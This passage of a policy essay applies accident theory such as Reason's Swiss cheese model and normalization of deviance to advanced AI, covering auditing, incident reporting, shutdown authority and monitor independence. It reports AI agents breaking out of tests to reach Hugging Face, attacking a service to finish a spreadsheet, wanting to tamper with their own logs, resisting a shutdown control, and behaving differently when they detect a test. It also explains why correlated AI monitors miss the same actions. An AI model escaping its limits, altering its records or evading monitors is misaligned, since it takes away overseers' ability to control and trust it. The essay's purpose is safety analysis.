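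The respondents were volunteers, the questionnaire was new, and Perneger had made the drawing harder to read by hiding its labels. But 89% of the same people called the model very or quite useful. Their opinion is therefore weak evidence that the model helps them in the way Reason intended.

Reason himself put usefulness first. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he and two colleagues wrote in 2006 that no "crucial experiment" could refute the model, and that he had never intended it to be a scientific model of that kind. He was right about the experiment, because no accident could count against a model that allows accidents to come mostly from latent conditions, mostly from active failures or from any mixture of the two.

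Researchers can still test whether the model is useful. They could give two groups of investigators the same evidence, ask only one group to use the model, and compare the remedies each proposes. If the group using the model proposed better remedies, the model would be a good guide for investigators. That would not show that accidents happen the way the model describes, because it could help just by reminding investigators of important questions, as a checklist does.

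### Can latent conditions predict accidents?

Two of Reason's claims are easier to test than the model as a whole. He believed that people could find latent conditions before an accident, and that systems with more of these conditions would have more accidents.

The six cases support the first claim, at least in part. People identified important weaknesses before several of the accidents, although BP's list of major risks did not include the unit that exploded at Texas City.

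To test the second claim, researchers would have to measure latent conditions at many sites and then wait to see which sites have accidents. They could measure these conditions using the general failure types from Shell's Tripod project, or surveys of safety climate, which ask staff how seriously their workplace takes safety. The surveys have to come before the accidents, because a recent accident can itself lower people's opinion of safety at work.

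No large study seems to have shown that poor Tripod scores or a poor safety climate predict major accidents. Kjellén's comparison of matched companies showed only that good safety information was correlated with safety. The study of American mines compared events in one year with deaths in the next, as a test of prediction should, but it counted precursors such as roof falls instead of latent conditions.

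Major accidents are too rare for an easy test. Suppose that inspectors divide 100 refineries into a better half and a worse half, and that the worse half really has three times the risk, 1.5% a year compared with 0.5%. In ten years, researchers would expect about 7.5 major accidents in the worse half and 2.5 in the better half. If there were ten accidents in all, at least nine would have to be in the worse half before the usual statistical test could rule out chance. The probability of this is only

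10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 24%

so the study would probably fail even though the inspectors were right. With 400 refineries, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

Researchers could get an answer much sooner by counting large releases of dangerous substances instead of disasters. If the 100 refineries averaged one such release each per year, with the same threefold difference, researchers would expect 75 releases in the worse half and 25 in the better half after one year. This would test whether inspectors can find the conditions that cause releases. It would be good evidence about explosions only if the same conditions also weaken the safeguards that stop a release from leading to an explosion.

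## Applying the lessons to advanced AI

Researchers began applying accident theory to AI years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Maas (2018), a legal scholar, argued in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* that many AI systems have both properties Perrow thought dangerous. They are complex, because nobody can fully see how a trained model reaches its answers. Many, such as automated share trading systems, are also tightly coupled, because they act too fast for people to step in. Maas thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, but he made exceptions. For example, a biased program that advises courts on sentencing does real harm, but courts work slowly enough for somebody to notice its errors.

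*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, focused more on the companies that build AI. It recommended that each appoint a chief risk officer, have internal auditors report directly to the board, and use several layers of protection, illustrated as slices of Swiss cheese. In one of its examples, OpenAI researchers tidying some code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a training run, and overnight the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

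Its use of Challenger is less convincing. It presents the disaster as proof that catastrophes happen even without competitive pressure. The space race had faded by 1986, but NASA was under heavy pressure to keep to its launch schedule.

### How good are the analogies?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned, including the dangers of constant rush and of cultures that discourage reporting bad news. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that a rise in interest rates could badly hurt the bank. Its risk department responded by changing the test's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

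Another of their lessons is that a system can be unsafe even when its parts work. Their example is Chernobyl, where they say investigators found no departure from procedure. Reason, however, described operators who improvised and disabled the reactor's remaining defences. The Tempe crash is a better example, since almost nothing on the car malfunctioned.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when these distract from how harm arises in real systems. They are right that a model's surroundings matter. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face without a route to the internet. But a model can also carry dangerous behavior from one setting to another, as happened when an agent attacked a software service to finish a spreadsheet.

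Their objection to considering hypothetical future AI is harder to reconcile with their own recommendation of the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. Safety engineers have always had to think about accidents that have not happened yet, and there is no good reason to exempt future AI models.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory. They identify four mechanisms behind earlier disasters and look for each in AI companies. The parallels are not equally close:

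| Mechanism | Earlier example | Parallel in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | The shuttle's launch schedule | Rivalry between developers, and between the United States and China | Well, although OpenAI did delay its main product in August 2026 |
| False assurance from past success | 24 safe shuttle flights | Earlier models that caused no disaster | Well, and a new model has an even shorter record |
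| Structural secrecy | Warnings that never reached Three Mile Island | Safety findings that do not reach the people who decide on a release | Well: those who restarted OpenAI's tests in July did not know about the message board |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff who certified Boeing's aircraft | Developers that write and enforce their own safety policies | Partly, since AI never had much oversight to erode |

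The theory also applies only where there is a norm to deviate from. Burnt O-rings were a clear departure from the shuttle's design, but AI developers have few settled standards of this kind. Barkett and colleagues accept this and think it makes the problem worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard.

They acknowledge that their evidence is ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have rewritten their safety policies, which could reflect either normalisation or learning. To tell these apart, they suggest checking whether companies revise their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves. The test is sensible, but competitors now release models so often that almost any revision will follow a release.

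### Where AI strains the model

As the July break-in showed, an AI agent may search for weaknesses instead of meeting them by chance, so removing most of them may not keep it out. Suppose a building has 100 doors and ten are unlocked. A person who tries one door at random has a 10% chance of getting in. If a guard locks nine of the ten, the chance falls to 1%. But a person who tries every door will still get in unless the guard locks all ten.

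KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was far stronger than human players but had a latent weakness that ordinary games had not revealed. Researchers found it by deliberately searching for weaknesses, and it let amateurs beat KataGo consistently, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese model assumes random failure. The objection is unfair to Reason, who thought managers' decisions created many of the holes, but it is a good reason not to rely on the diagram when the hazard is an agent that can search for holes. Searching takes time, though, and failed attempts leave traces, so monitoring is more useful against an agent than against a leak.

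Developers increasingly use AI models to watch other models, which creates a risk of common-cause failure. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions, and the developer adds another that is equally good. If their mistakes are independent, both monitors miss 0.25% of dangerous actions. If the new monitor is closely related to the old one and misses 80% of the actions the old one misses, both miss 4%, or 16 times as many. METR saw a hint of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July break-in. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents, some of which were copies of it.

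Copying can also spread one defect to a very large number of users. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to a popular security program in 2024, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. Suppose 1,000 companies use different software, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure each year. There is a 63% chance that at least one will fail in a given year, which would warn the others. If they all use the same model, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average number of failures is the same. But on average, no company fails in 999 years out of 1,000, and all of them fail in the remaining year.

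One advantage of copies is that a developer running a model on its own computers can correct them all at once, though it cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

Finally, developers have only a short experience with any one model. They can run far more tests on a model than NASA could fly shuttles, but the model also performs far more tasks in use. If a new model completes 10,000 test tasks without escaping its limits, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 300 escapes daily. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. Developers must gather much of the evidence again for each new model.

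### The law in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, American federal law left most of these problems to the companies. The heads of six of them had signed an accord with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord included safety checks by internal and external auditors but was voluntary. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September.

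Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Members of both parties support safety rules for the most advanced models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues expected that states might move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). California and the European Union already had rules on reporting serious AI incidents.

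### Finding latent conditions early

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so the reports do not go straight to the regulator that could punish the people who file them. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

A shared place for reports could have helped before the July break-in. If the two groups at OpenAI that saw the agents' message board had both reported it there, somebody might have recognised a pattern before the tests restarted.

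A bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations at the University of Virginia, warned in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that companies may hide problems if they are automatically punished for reporting them. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where a company often knows about a defect that outsiders can't see. He thought companies needed both encouragement to disclose and credible penalties if they failed to act. The law could do both by protecting people who report promptly and penalising companies that conceal incidents.

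The main weakness of any reporting system is that people can report only what they recognise. A pilot who narrowly misses another aircraft knows it, but Maas pointed out that for some AI systems it is unclear what a near-accident would look like. If a model does the right thing in a test only because it has detected that it is being tested, its developer may record the result as a success.

### Keeping safeguards independent

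Boeing's 737 MAX shows the need for independent sensors and independent safety reviewers. The aircraft's software relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Faulty readings led to two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check the design, but Boeing's own employees did much of this work on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled engineers who raised concerns.

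For AI, technical independence could mean a network block that works whatever the model does, or a monitor from a different family of models. Maas similarly recommended using a variety of AI designs but warned, like Perrow, that extra safeguards add parts that can fail in unexpected ways.

Independent oversight would require outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can judge little beyond a particular system. At the next level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI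 models and might benefit from more auditing, but their low opinion of current audits does not make those organisations look good.

The September accord's promise of external auditors therefore means little unless the companies say how much the auditors can see. The FRONTIER Act would make independent audits compulsory. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make even a sound audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want companies to combine occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change.

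### Giving safety staff authority to stop work

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a fictional story about a risk officer who warns that a new model could help hackers. The other executives outvote the officer. When the officer objects to the next model, the chief executive replies that everything turned out fine last time. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position before Challenger's last flight.

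Software companies have found a partial answer in the error budget, which Kroll and colleagues describe. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. If a website must work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, new features have to wait. Managers can still overrule the limit, but they must explain why in a written review. The main benefit is that they set the limit before anybody is impatient to launch.

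An AI developer could decide before training begins that any confirmed escape will stop the run until someone outside the project approves a restart. Barkett and colleagues add that the people who can halt a release should not answer to those who want to ship it. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after a serious alert is a step in this direction.

No federal law gives safety staff such authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. A shutdown control also has to work, and David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that one had recently failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

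The error budget is weak because it depends on the company's self-interest. A website that keeps failing loses customers within days, so managers have a reason to respect the limit. But a company that ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster will probably never suffer for it. Without outside pressure, its managers may overrule the limit whenever a competitor gets ahead.

### Investigating failures openly

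The NTSB investigates air crashes independently of the FAA and the industry, and it publishes its findings. Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) reported that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned both agencies as examples for AI. The FAA can ground an aircraft, but the NTSB can only recommend changes.

AI had no equivalent of the NTSB in 2026. The NTSB examined Uber's safeguards and remedies after the Tempe crash, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or remedies.

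The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced on 18 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The board would look for root causes and recommend improvements, but it could not enforce them or assign legal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The NTSB has no enforcement power either, so this limit is less worrying than the requirement that a majority of members vote for each investigation. That requirement could leave politically awkward incidents unexamined.

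The main difficulty would be getting reliable evidence. Wreckage usually stays at the crash site, but the records of an AI incident are on the developer's computers, and METR found that many of the July agents were interested in tampering with their own records. Investigators would need reliable logs that agents cannot change and the right to copy records quickly. They might also have to delay publishing some technical details until other companies had fixed the same flaws.

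### Which incidents are worth counting?

A developer that judged safety by its total number of AI incidents would repeat BP's mistake with injury rates. If offensive or wrong answers fell from 9,990 a year to 4,995 while its agents' attempts to break into other systems rose from 10 to 20, the total would fall by almost 50%.

How often a model produces toxic language is another poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that training a model to please its users makes it less likely to write something toxic, but can also make it better at planning and writing code. A safety score based on toxicity can therefore improve while the model becomes capable of more harm. A long period without a serious incident is not reassuring either. Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time injury before it exploded.

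Better indicators would measure whether the safeguards against a particular hazard work. The following are proposals, and nobody has yet shown that they predict major AI accidents:

| Proposed indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted dangerous actions that a monitor catches | Whether the monitor works | The tests may be too easy, like lifting the alarm's float with a rod at Texas City |
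| Share of the actions one monitor misses that another also misses | Whether the monitors are really independent | The planted actions may not include a blind spot that both share |
| Time from a serious alert to a pause | Whether people act on warnings | Staff may downgrade alerts to improve the figure |
| Attempts to get past a limit, per 1,000 hours of agents' work | Whether a new model is more inclined to break rules | Better detection raises the number, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test |
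| Share of repairs that survive an attack by a new route | Whether engineers have fixed the general problem | The testers may be less skilled than the next model |
| Number of safety limits that managers waived before a release | Whether the company is getting used to exceptions | Managers can avoid waivers by setting weak limits |

Independence between monitors would be fairly easy to measure. If two monitors each miss 50 of 1,000 planted actions and their misses are independent, the second should miss only two or three of the 50 that the first missed. If it misses 40 of them, the developer gains very little by adding it.

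A developer should not tie bonuses to any of these numbers, for the reasons that applied at Texas City. It should also read the reports behind them. A single agent's escape from a supposedly secure sandbox deserves a full investigation, even if it hardly changes the annual figure.

### What if the first accident cannot be reversed?

Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but this method requires people to survive the accident and understand it. Barkett and colleagues warn that people might be unable to do either after a large enough AI failure. According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson argued in his essay that AI companies use far less redundancy than the nuclear industry, even though an irreversible loss of control would be much worse than a meltdown.

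This is a strong objection to waiting for accidents, but a weaker one to learning from precursors. The industry could have learned from the near miss at Davis-Besse how to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The July break-in did limited harm and revealed a great deal about OpenAI's safeguards.

Even so, precursors may come too late. For example, a new model might have a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, with nine more models to follow. If developers learn nothing, the total risk over the ten models is about 18%. If they learn enough from precursors to halve the risk with each new model, the total falls to about 4%. But about half of that comes from the first model, before developers have learned anything.

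Some disasters might also have no useful precursors. A model could suddenly become capable of serious harm, or behave well until people could no longer stop it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, and the history of industrial accidents cannot settle the question, because refinery equipment works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

For hazards like these, developers need good evidence of safety before they proceed. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is a precedent. One of its scientists calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and the team kept checking the calculation until the day of the test in 1945. They could not learn the answer by trial and error, but they could work from well-understood physics, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of how their models behave.

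Developers can still release a model in stages and require positive evidence of safety before each stage, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as Thiokol's engineers expected on the night before Challenger's launch. But staged release works only if mistakes in the early stages are survivable. If a model might do irreversible harm during testing, its developer would need evidence of safety before training it.
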